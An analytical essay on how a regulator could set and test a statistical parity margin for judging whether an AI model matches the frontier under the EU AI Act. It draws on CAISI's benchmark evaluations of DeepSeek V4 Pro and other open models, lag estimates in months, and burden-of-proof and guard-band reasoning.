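A 198-question test such as GPQA Diamond can show parity only to within about seven points. If the models disagreed on the same share of tasks, the 50-task SWE-bench subset proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues could show parity to within 14 points, and the full 500 tasks to within 4.4. If "negligible" means one point, a provider would need almost 10,000 questions for each benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with "light-weight".

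The stricter 2.5% error rate raises all these numbers by about 27%, so a five-point margin requires 500 questions instead of 400. The numbers rise more if the candidate is truly slightly worse than the reference. With a three-point margin, the test needs about 2,500 questions if the candidate is one point worse and 9,900 if it is two points worse. A candidate within the margin can easily fail if the test is too short to allow for a small true gap.

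Repeated runs help when there are no more questions to add. Some of the 16% disagreement is run-to-run noise. If that noise accounts for half of the variance of the difference, five runs per question reduce the number of questions needed for a three-point margin from 1,100 to 660, but the evaluator has to collect 3,300 answers from each model instead of 1,100. Under the same assumption, even unlimited runs on a 198-question test would only lower the achievable margin from 7.1 points to 5.0.

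The normal approximation fails here too, on short tests where the models almost always agree. If they agree on all 50 questions, it gives a margin of error of zero, but the reference model could still be the only one to succeed on up to 5.8% of the wider pool of questions, at 95% confidence. Even with perfect agreement, it takes 59 questions to rule out a five-point shortfall.

### Three ways to choose the margin

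The chapter lets a provider ignore capability gains that cause no material increase in risk. By the same logic, the margin would be the largest gap in scores that leaves the risk practically unchanged. To find that gap, an evaluator needs to know how risk varies with the benchmark score.

Providers who follow the Code have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and define measurable levels of capability at which the risk changes. But Campos expects these estimates to be ranges at first, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. A range that wide is too rough to show whether a three-point difference on a benchmark matters.

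It is more practical to link benchmark scores to a test closer to the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing models scoring ten points higher on a programming benchmark tend to have a success rate four points higher in simulated cyberattacks. If the regulator considers a two-point difference in attack success immaterial, the margin on the benchmark is five points. The relationship might not hold for a model that its developer trained specifically for the benchmark. Risk could also jump once a model can complete the last step of an attack, so a tiny gap in benchmark scores could correspond to a large difference in danger. Even so, this is the only one of the three methods that starts from the harm the AI Act is meant to prevent.

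A regulator could set the margin in months of progress and decide that a model matches the frontier if it is no more than, say, three months behind. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a model three months behind would have a time horizon 38% or 51% shorter than the best model's.

Non-specialists can understand a margin in months, and it fits the Commission's view that the frontier moves. It also works for tests with different scales. But it can require more data than exist. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good models are within the 38% margin, METR would need about three and a half times as many tasks as it had in January, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models' errors. On tests scored in percentages, progress slows as scores approach 100%, so three months might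 add six points when a test is new and half a point when scores are near the maximum. A three-month lag is also a weak indicator of danger, since a model that posed a systemic risk in June still poses one in September unless defences have improved.

The evaluator could test several models that everyone accepts as frontier and set the margin at the gap between the best and the weakest. A candidate within that margin would be no further behind the best model than the weakest accepted frontier model is. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting gave o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025.

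The measured spread in scores is too large because it includes noise. On a 200-question test, five equally capable models with true scores of 76% would differ by about five points from best to worst, if the correlation between their results were 0.5. A regulator who used that range as the margin would be basing it entirely on chance, so the regulator has to estimate the noise and remove it first. Someone also has to decide which models belong to the group, and adding one weak model widens the margin for everyone.

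The experts said they drafted the chapter on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, which gives a rough check on any proposed margin. A margin that brought in 40 would be much wider than they had in mind. But the number of providers should not set the margin directly, because more companies could in fact develop dangerous models.

### Percentage points near the ends of the scale

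A fixed margin in percentage points allows a larger relative increase in errors when scores are higher. If the reference model scores 76% and the candidate scores three points lower, the candidate makes 27 errors per 100 questions, compared with the reference model's 24. If the reference model scores 97%, the same three-point gap means the candidate makes six errors compared with three, twice as many.

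A margin based on odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) adjusts for this. A drop from 76% to 73% reduces the odds by about 15%, as does a drop from 97% to 96.5%. A three-point margin at 76% is therefore equivalent to a half-point margin at 97%.

If two models each score 97% and exactly one of them is right on 3% of the questions, an evaluator could show parity within three points with about 210 questions, but would need about 7,400 to show parity within half a point. With a fixed margin in points, the easiest way to "prove" a match is therefore to pick a test that both models have nearly mastered. The Code's clause has the same weakness, since a test that is too easy cannot show that the new model is more capable. The requirement that benchmarks be relevant and state-of-the-art should exclude the worst cases.

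Comparing odds does not correct for errors in the answer key. If 2% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, and differences above that level reflect those errors.

The problem can be more serious when scores are low, as they are on many tests of dangerous skills because the tasks are so hard. If the reference model solves 3% of a set of cyberattack tasks, a new model that solves 6% is within a three-point margin, although it succeeds twice as often. For such tests, a regulator would probably want a limit on the ratio of the two scores, and enough tasks to measure that ratio.

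### Is any margin arbitrary?

If a model qualifies as a match with a five-point margin but not with a four-point one, its provider could fairly ask why the regulator chose five. None of the three methods gives an exact margin, because each depends on a judgement about what risk is immaterial, how many months count or which models belong to the frontier. Two careful regulators could choose margins of three and six points.

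The objection is correct, but it also applies to the other readings of "match". The point-estimate reading has a margin of zero, and the Act contains no reason why half a point should decide the matter. The overlap rule has a margin that varies with the length of the test. The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also a judgement expressed as a round number. A regulator that publishes a margin and the reasons for it gives providers something specific to challenge, and it can apply the same margin to all of them.

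The provider needs to set the margin before the test, because someone who already knows that the candidate's lower bound is −8.6 points can choose a margin of eight or nine depending on the verdict they want. Appendix 2 does not prevent a provider from deciding what "negligible" means after seeing the scores.

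## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A regulator that sets its parity margin in months needs a measurement of how far a model is behind the frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published such measurements. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

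V4 Pro would also be hard to classify under the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. If the estimate is right, the EU would have to show that V4 Pro matches the most advanced models, or designate it on other grounds.

### Nine benchmarks and one score

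The table shows the results for V4 Pro and three US models.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
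| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

Two of the nine benchmarks are held out, so developers cannot easily train on them. One is PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation shares with only a few outsiders. Another of the nine, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 hacking challenges. V4 Pro attempted only some of them, and CAISI estimated the rest of its score statistically.

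The overall score comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI uses the simplest version, with one parameter per task:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The evaluator estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The equation has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ranking, with tasks in place of opposing models. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

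It then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task, and 400 points multiply them by ten. If Opus 4.6 has an even chance on some task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a chance of 82%, V4 Pro 24% and GPT-5.4 mini 19%. (The calculations on CAISI's results in this section are the present author's.)

### One clear gap and one unclear gap

CAISI states that the ± after each overall score is a 95% confidence interval, so V4 Pro's ±28 means a standard error of about 14 points. The next table shows the gaps under this reading and under the mistaken reading of ± as a standard error, assuming the models' errors are independent.

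| Comparison | Gap (points) | 95% interval, correct reading | 95% interval if ± were a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 minus V4 Pro | 199 | 160 to 238 | 123 to 275 |
| V4 Pro minus GPT-5.4 mini | 51 | −3 to 105 | −55 to 157 |

Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead on this set of tests either way. Its odds of solving a task are between 2.5 and 3.9 times those of V4 Pro.

V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are statistically indistinguishable under either reading, but only barely under the correct one. The models took mostly the same tests, so their errors may be correlated, and a correlation above about 0.12 would make the gap significant. CAISI has the task-level results needed to check this. It calls the two scores similar and uses GPT-5.4 mini as the reference for comparing prices. The similarity is a reasonable basis for that comparison, but it would be weak evidence that the models match, because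 V4 Pro's odds could still be 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's.

### From points to months

To turn a score into a lag, an evaluator plots the leading models' scores against their release dates and fits a straight line. The lag is the time between the date when the line reached the candidate's score and the date of the candidate's release:

Lag = D − (S − a) / b

D is the candidate's release date, in months from a fixed starting date, and S is its score. The line has height a at the starting date and rises by b points per month.

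CAISI fitted such lines to the leading US and Chinese models and found them roughly eight months apart. It also names GPT-5 as a match for V4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out.

CAISI's write-up does not include the slope, but a rough value is enough to convert the error in points to months. If GPT-5 also scored 800, the US frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months before GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. V4 Pro's ±28 points would then correspond to only about half a month in either direction.

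The line has its own error, because individual models scatter around it. Approximately,

Margin of the lag = √(margin of the score² + margin of the line²) / b

Suppose the line is fitted to ten evenly spaced models whose scores are typically 80 points away from it. The line's 95% margin is then ±58 points in the middle and ±108 at either end. Combined with the error in the score, this makes the uncertainty in the lag ±1.2 months in the middle and ±2.1 months at the ends. August 2025 is near the middle of a line that starts in late 2024, so "about 8 months" would mean roughly seven to ten months.

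A miss of 80 points is plausible. Opus 4.6 scored 999 points, a level that a line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 reaches in late November 2025, but Anthropic released the model in February 2026. By this measure, one of the leading US models was more than two months behind at release, and a regulator with a two-month margin would have excluded it.

### Three tests account for the gap

CAISI's intervals do not measure how the result would change with a different set of benchmarks. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, 16 on PortBench and 14 on the hacking challenges. On the other six tests, it averages 87.8%, slightly above Opus's 87.2%.

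In a one-parameter statistical model, the ability estimate depends only on the weighted number of tasks an AI model solves, not on which ones. The weighted averages over the five domains are 70.7% for Opus and 63.1% for V4 Pro, and those three tests account for the whole difference. Dropping abstract reasoning would shrink the gap from 7.7 points to 5.3, while dropping mathematics would raise it to 10.3. The domains have unequal influence despite their equal weights, because all four models score at least 90% on every mathematics test and so can hardly differ there.

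We can roughly estimate the uncertainty by treating the five domains as a random sample of all the domains CAISI might have tested. The gaps are 14, 10.5, −0.5, 17 and −2.7 points. Their average has a standard error of 3.9, and with only five values the 95% interval runs from 3 points in V4 Pro's favour to 19 in Opus's. The gap that was five times its margin of error is therefore no longer significant. CAISI did not draw its domains at random, and someone who cares about exactly these five can ignore this interval, but anyone making a claim about "capabilities" in general needs a similar one.

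According to CAISI, the results DeepSeek published, on tests it chose, would instead make V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also gave every model the same agent software and token budgets. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond check would have revealed a failure like R1's 7.1%, though perhaps not one that affects only long agent tasks.

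There are still good reasons for caution. CAISI built two of the three decisive tests, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. Committing to tests in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing tests by their results, but the tests can still favor one side. CAISI also works for a government with a stake in the answer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published with CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". That evaluation used 19 benchmarks and did not give a lag in months.

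The political framing is a reason to want the task-level data, but it is not evidence that the scores are wrong. CAISI also published results that favour DeepSeek, such as its finding that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

### Why other estimates are shorter

DeepSeek's claim was more modest than the one CAISI inferred from its data. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that the model falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier.

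| Estimate by | Models | Tests | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | nine benchmarks in five domains | about 8 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | standard reasoning benchmarks | 3–6 |
| Epoch AI | best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | index of many benchmarks | 4 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | simulated network attack | more than 7 |

The last two rows come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On the short tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the 32-step network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag also covers GLM-5.2, a later open model from the Chinese company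 Z.ai. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few, and thinks its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly.

The kind of task therefore matters even within one field and one institution, and so does whether developers could have trained on the tests. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI says its estimate of four months may be too short for the same reason. Applying the LessWrong correction to that estimate gives roughly CAISI's eight months, which depends heavily on held-out tests. The LessWrong analysis also warns that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting V4 Pro itself.

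Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the definition of a match. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and looks for the last date on which the leading model was "not significantly better". It resamples its benchmark scores many times and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag on the same data grows from four months to six. These two tests are versions of the "no detectable difference" and point-estimate definitions of a match. The first has the same flaw as the overlap rule, because noisier scores would make open models look more up to date.

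The evaluators also measure the lag from different dates. When CAISI matches V4 Pro with GPT-5, it counts from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch AI would count from the last day GPT-5 led, and in its table GPT-5 appears to have led until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Counting from then gives V4 Pro a lag of 5.2 months instead of 8.5. Both methods are valid, but CAISI's measures how long ago a model this good first appeared, while Epoch AI's measures how long ago such a model stopped being the best.

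Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag vary just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index by the company Artificial Analysis to match it with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

The estimated gap also depends on which models are compared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a later Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. An estimate for two models need not agree with an average over five months of releases. A margin of "three months behind the frontier" would be unclear until the regulator specified the tests, what counts as a match and the starting date.

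### Accuracy on a test and beyond it

Even with an agreed set of benchmarks, evaluators can measure two kinds of accuracy. CAISI and another NIST laboratory distinguish them in the report NIST AI 800-3, which NIST summarised in *New Report* (February 2026). **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the fixed questions in the test. **Generalized accuracy** is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions.

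The average score estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the errors of the two estimates differ in the same way as the run-to-run and task-sampling intervals for ExpertCrowd-SWE. In NIST's results on GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST AI 800-3 also proposes a generalized linear mixed model, which is close to the model CAISI used for V4 Pro. In its simplest form, it has the same formula for the chance of success but treats the difficulties δⱼ as random draws from a bell curve. The evaluator estimates the curve's width and can then predict results on new questions. Across 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this method often gave narrower intervals than averaging. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which evaluators can partly check against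 the data.

Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure for Article 3(64), but CAISI does not state which kind of uncertainty its ±28 points cover. It has promised a fuller account of the method. If the ±28 points cover only the fixed tasks, the interval for a claim about similar tasks is wider. Neither kind of uncertainty covers the choice of PortBench or ARC-AGI-2, because "similar questions" means more questions like those already in the test.

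### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, names GPT-5.2 as the model's match in overall capability and Opus 4.6 as its match in cyber, rather than giving a headline lag in months. GPT-5.2 came out about six months before GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 about four months before, so a single lag would have hidden the difference between overall capability and cyber. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The results table no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 the most.

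The new charts also show the uncertainty in the trend. CAISI fits each line to the record-setting models since OpenAI's o1 and draws a 95% Working–Hotelling band around it, which covers the whole line at once. With ten models, the band is about 29% wider than an interval for a single date. It does not correct for the fact that models chosen for setting records tend to have had some good luck in their scores. With standard errors of about 14 points, that luck should add well under half a month to a lag.

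For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. Using this prompt is sensible if the aim is to measure what the model can do, but its effect on scores is larger than any of the published error bars on those tests.

In the July table of benchmark results, the ± marks a standard error instead of a 95% interval. Some of these errors look too small for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on new problems of the same kind. V4 Pro scored 97.1 ± 1.2 on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME. Getting 204 answers right out of 210 would produce those numbers, which suggests that CAISI ran each problem seven times and counted every answer as independent. The standard error for generalized accuracy could be as high as 3.1 points.

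The effect may be larger on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 flags per flaw for progress towards a full attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9, and that margin is consistent with treating all 1,968 outcomes (41 flaws × 16 flags × 3 runs) as independent. But the flags for each flaw mark successive stages of one attack, so they tend to be earned or missed together. If they always were, and repeated runs gave the same results, the standard error would be 6.4 points.

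Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, almost three points higher than before. That change is about two standard errors of the difference if ±0.9 is right, so either the set-up changed or the reported error was too small.

The joint assessment gives no lag in months for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wider interval than other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI and CAISI still found a gap far larger than the noise. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the US models managed on about 20 of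 the 41 flaws.

Yet Kimi K3 had just finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models, as a White House adviser has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about attacks from those outputs. This explanation is unproven, but if it is right, no general benchmark would have revealed the weakness.

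## How a regulator can treat a model it cannot tell apart from the frontier

CAISI could leave open whether V4 Pro was better than GPT-5.4 mini, because no legal duty depended on the answer. The European Commission has to decide, because a provider either has the systemic-risk duties for a model or does not. If testing doesn't show whether the model matches the frontier, the decision depends on who has to prove what.

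The regulator's options depend mainly on how much compute was used to train the model. If training compute crossed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. If it stayed below the threshold, as Epoch AI estimates for V4 Pro, the Commission has to make the case for designating the model.

### One result under two procedures

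Suppose a candidate takes a 198-question test and scores 3 points, or six questions, below the reference model. The paired standard error is 2.8 points, which would happen if only the candidate was right on 12 questions and only the reference model on 18. The regulator set a parity margin of five points before the test. (The calculations in this section are the present author's. They use the normal approximation, treat questions as independent and keep the standard error at 2.8 for other scores on the same test. All the cost figures are invented.)

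With a one-sided error rate of 5%, the candidate could be anywhere from 7.6 points worse than the reference model to 1.6 points better. This range includes −5, so the data don't establish whether the candidate is within the 5-point margin or falls short by more.

In a rebuttal, the provider has to show that the model falls short of the frontier. It can't, so the model keeps its classification. If the Commission is instead trying to designate the model, it has to show that the model matches the frontier. Since it can't do that either, the model stays unclassified unless the Commission has other evidence. The table extends this to other scores on the same test.

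| Candidate's score | Provider's rebuttal | Commission's designation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9.6 points below the reference | succeeds | has no support from the score |
| Between 9.6 and 0.4 points below | fails | needs other evidence |
| Less than 0.4 points below, or higher | fails | has support from the score |

The middle row covers a range of more than nine points, and even two equally capable models would produce a result in that range 44% of the time. When a result falls in that range, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has the heavier duties, while a model with the same score trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP does not.

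The compute figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate for V4 Pro is only 3% below the threshold, and an outsider can hardly estimate training compute that precisely. So a small error in the compute estimate can determine who has to prove whether the model matches the frontier.

### What a provider has to show

Under Article 52(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. One way is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to produce the evidence, and its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

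The guidelines do not give a confidence level for "manifestly". On a strict reading, the provider has to show at 95% confidence that the shortfall exceeds the margin. But calling something into question is less than disproving it, so a provider could argue that a probable shortfall is enough.

Both readings give the same result for the candidate above. If every possible gap was equally likely before the test, there is a 24% chance that the candidate is more than five points below the reference model. Its provider would therefore lose even if it had to show only that such a shortfall was more likely than not. The readings give different results for a candidate that scores seven points lower, which has a 76% chance of such a shortfall. Its provider would win on the lenient reading and lose on the strict one.

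Timing makes a rebuttal harder because the provider may have to make its case before there is a model to test. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, and it presents its arguments with that notification. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate compute before the main training run, so they may have to notify that early. They can then submit benchmark scores forecast from, for example, the results of smaller models. If such a forecast is typically off by three points, the standard error of the gap grows from 2.8 to 4.1, and the forecast shortfall has to be 11.8 points instead of 9.6.

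A provider may also lack the reference model's answers, as DeepSeek did when it compared R1 with o1. If the reference model scores 76% and the candidate 73%, an unpaired comparison on 198 questions has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the shortfall has to exceed 12.2 points. The Commission could largely solve this by testing the reference model and giving providers its result on every question.

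The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and strongly advises providers to submit details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider has to manage.

If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it has to send the provider a draft of its decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The duties continue throughout this process. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision was based on incorrect or seriously incomplete information.

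### What the Commission has to show

A provider generally does not have to notify the Commission of a model that stays below the compute threshold, however capable the model is. According to the guidelines, this will change only if a delegated act adds other criteria, such as benchmarks. Until then, the Commission has to identify such a model itself and designate it under Article 52(4).

Recital 111, as given by the AI Act Service Desk, provides for designation "if it is found" that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold captures. Failing to detect a difference is not a finding of equivalence. If the standard error were ten times as large, the same three-point gap would give a 53% chance of a match within the margin, and that figure would come almost entirely from the assumption made before the test.

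The Commission can add evidence from Annex XIII of the Act, which contains the criteria for designation. Springlex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the annex, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. All of these help to predict capability. Suppose that earlier models with similar data and compute trailed the frontier by six points on average, with a standard deviation of four. The Commission can combine this prediction with the test result by weighting each by the inverse of its squared error:

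Combined gap = (−3/2.8² − 6/4²) / (1/2.8² + 1/4²) = −4.0 points

The standard error falls to 2.3 points, and the chance of a match within the margin falls from 76% to 67%. If similar models had trailed by only one point on average, the chance would rise to 88%. Evidence from the annex can strengthen or weaken the case for designation, but the probability stays below 95% in both cases.

Annex XIII also covers benchmarks, autonomy and access to tools. The European Commission says in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model that underlies AI agents. An agent test could therefore count for more than a small gap on a question-and-answer test, although agent tests are also quite noisy.

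The number of users is easier to measure than capability. Under the annex, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could use this count to argue that the model's impact is equivalent, without deciding whether its capabilities are. A provider might object that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so having many users should not be enough without them. The word "or" in "capabilities or an impact" supports the Commission, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

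### Four options

The burden of proof determines what happens if nobody does anything more. The regulator also has four ways to look for a better answer.

| Option | Main cost | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Duties for a model that may be well behind | Outcome of a failed rebuttal |
| Do not classify | No systemic-risk duties for a model that may be at the frontier | Outcome when the Commission cannot support a designation |
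| Test further | Money and time | Information from the provider, or possibly an evaluation by the AI Office |
| Classify provisionally and reassess | Duties for at least several months | Partial: reassessment after a designation |

To choose between classifying and not classifying, the regulator can compare the expected costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the model matches the frontier. If the regulator classifies the model, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of wrongful inclusion. If it does not classify the model, the expected cost is p times the cost of wrongful exclusion. Classifying is cheaper when

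p > cost of wrongful inclusion / (cost of wrongful inclusion + cost of wrongful exclusion)

Suppose unnecessary duties cost €5 million a year in testing, reports and security, and wrongly leaving a model out costs society €45 million a year in added risk. The regulator should then classify any model with more than a 10% chance of matching the frontier. The candidate has a 76% chance, so classifying it has an expected cost of €1.2 million a year, compared with €34 million for leaving it out. Even with other cost estimates, the regulator should classify this candidate unless unnecessary duties cost more than 3.2 times as much as wrongly leaving a model out.

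The cost of wrongful exclusion is hard to estimate because it depends on rare disasters. If the duties reduce the yearly chance of a €50 billion disaster by one in 1,000, omitting them has an expected cost of €50 million a year, and the threshold for classification is 9%. If they reduce it by only one in 100,000, the expected cost is €0.5 million and the threshold is 91%, so the regulator does not classify the candidate. To apply the rule, the regulator has to state its own estimate of this cost.

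A low probability threshold can also lead a regulator to treat models it knows nothing about as frontier models. If the regulator assumes beforehand that every gap is equally likely, a useless test gives nearly every model about a 50% chance of matching the frontier, which is above a 10% threshold. The regulator can prevent this by starting with a realistic estimate of how many models match. If only one in 20 models below the compute threshold does, a useless test leaves the probability at 5%, and the regulator does not treat the model as a frontier model.

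Under this rule, a Commission that designates only models with at least a 95% chance of matching acts as if wrongful inclusion were 19 times as bad as wrongful exclusion. If it also accepts rebuttals only when that chance is below 5%, it acts as if wrongful exclusion were 19 times as bad as wrongful inclusion. The relative weight of the two errors therefore changes by a factor of 361 at the compute threshold, although the possible harm is much the same on both sides of it.

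One defence of this difference is that an authority should need stronger grounds to impose duties on one company than a lawmaker needs to set a general rule. This justifies some difference between the procedures, though probably not a factor of 361. A weaker defence is that large training runs tend to produce more capable models. That is a reason to start with a higher probability above the threshold, but it does not change how serious an error is. The Act does not mention 95% in either procedure, so the Commission could choose less extreme levels and explain them.

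### Guard bands

Engineers face a similar problem when they use an imperfect instrument to check whether a part meets its specification. The metrology guide JCGM 106:2012, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The distance between them is called a guard band, and its position determines whether engineers become less likely to accept a bad part or to reject a good one.

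A buyer who wants to avoid bad parts can use guarded acceptance, in which the inspector accepts only parts that measure safely inside the tolerance. In guarded rejection, the inspector rejects only parts that measure clearly outside it. Police use guarded rejection when they issue speeding tickets. Suppose the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, police should issue tickets only for measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more.

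The tolerance limit for the candidate is five points below the reference model, and a guard band of 1.645 standard errors is 4.6 points wide. Adding the band to the limit puts the Commission's cut-off for designation at 0.4 points below the reference, and subtracting it puts the provider's cut-off for a rebuttal at 9.6 points below. Engineers often use a band of two standard uncertainties, which would move the cut-offs to 0.6 points above the reference model and 10.6 points below it.

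These are the same tests as before, but a guard band lets a provider plan for a specific score. If the regulator has announced the reference model, the margin and the test, and has estimated the standard error from earlier models, the provider knows before the test that a rebuttal requires a shortfall of 9.6 points.

The band has to account for every important source of noise. If the choice of prompt adds an error of two points to the gap, the standard error rises to 3.4 points and the band widens from 4.6 to 5.7 points. A regulator that includes only question-sampling variance would designate too many models on weak evidence and accept too many rebuttals.

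The regulator should position the band according to how much harm each kind of error would do. If both would do equal harm, the regulator can drop the band and use −5 as the cut-off in both procedures. This would settle every case, and the candidate would count as a match. But a model whose true gap is close to five points would have about an even chance of being classified either way.

### Testing further

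More questions would narrow the unresolved range, but the number needed depends on how close the true gap is to the five-point margin. If the candidate is as good as the reference model, about 380 questions would give an 80% chance of showing a match within that margin. If it is three points worse, the same chance would take about 2,400 questions. If it is exactly five points worse, no number of questions can settle whether it matches.

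Further testing can also cost more than it saves. With the costs above, classifying the candidate now has an expected cost of €1.2 million a year, so even perfect information could not save more than that. If new questions cost €500 each, the 2,200 extra ones would cost €1.1 million. This would hardly be worthwhile for one model over one year, but the regulator could reuse the questions for other candidates if it kept them secret.

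Who bears the burden of a delay depends on the procedure. During a rebuttal the duties already apply, so the provider must comply with them while testing continues. In a designation under Article 52(4), the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision, so the public bears the risk until then. A regulator that orders more tests is therefore also deciding, provisionally, whether the duties apply.

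The AI Office may be able to test some models itself. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can run its own evaluation under Article 92 if a provider supplies insufficient information. Mondaq describes these powers as a way to check compliance, so the provider of an unclassified model might object if the office used them to decide whether to classify it. The office can download an open-weight model like V4 Pro and run it without the provider's help.

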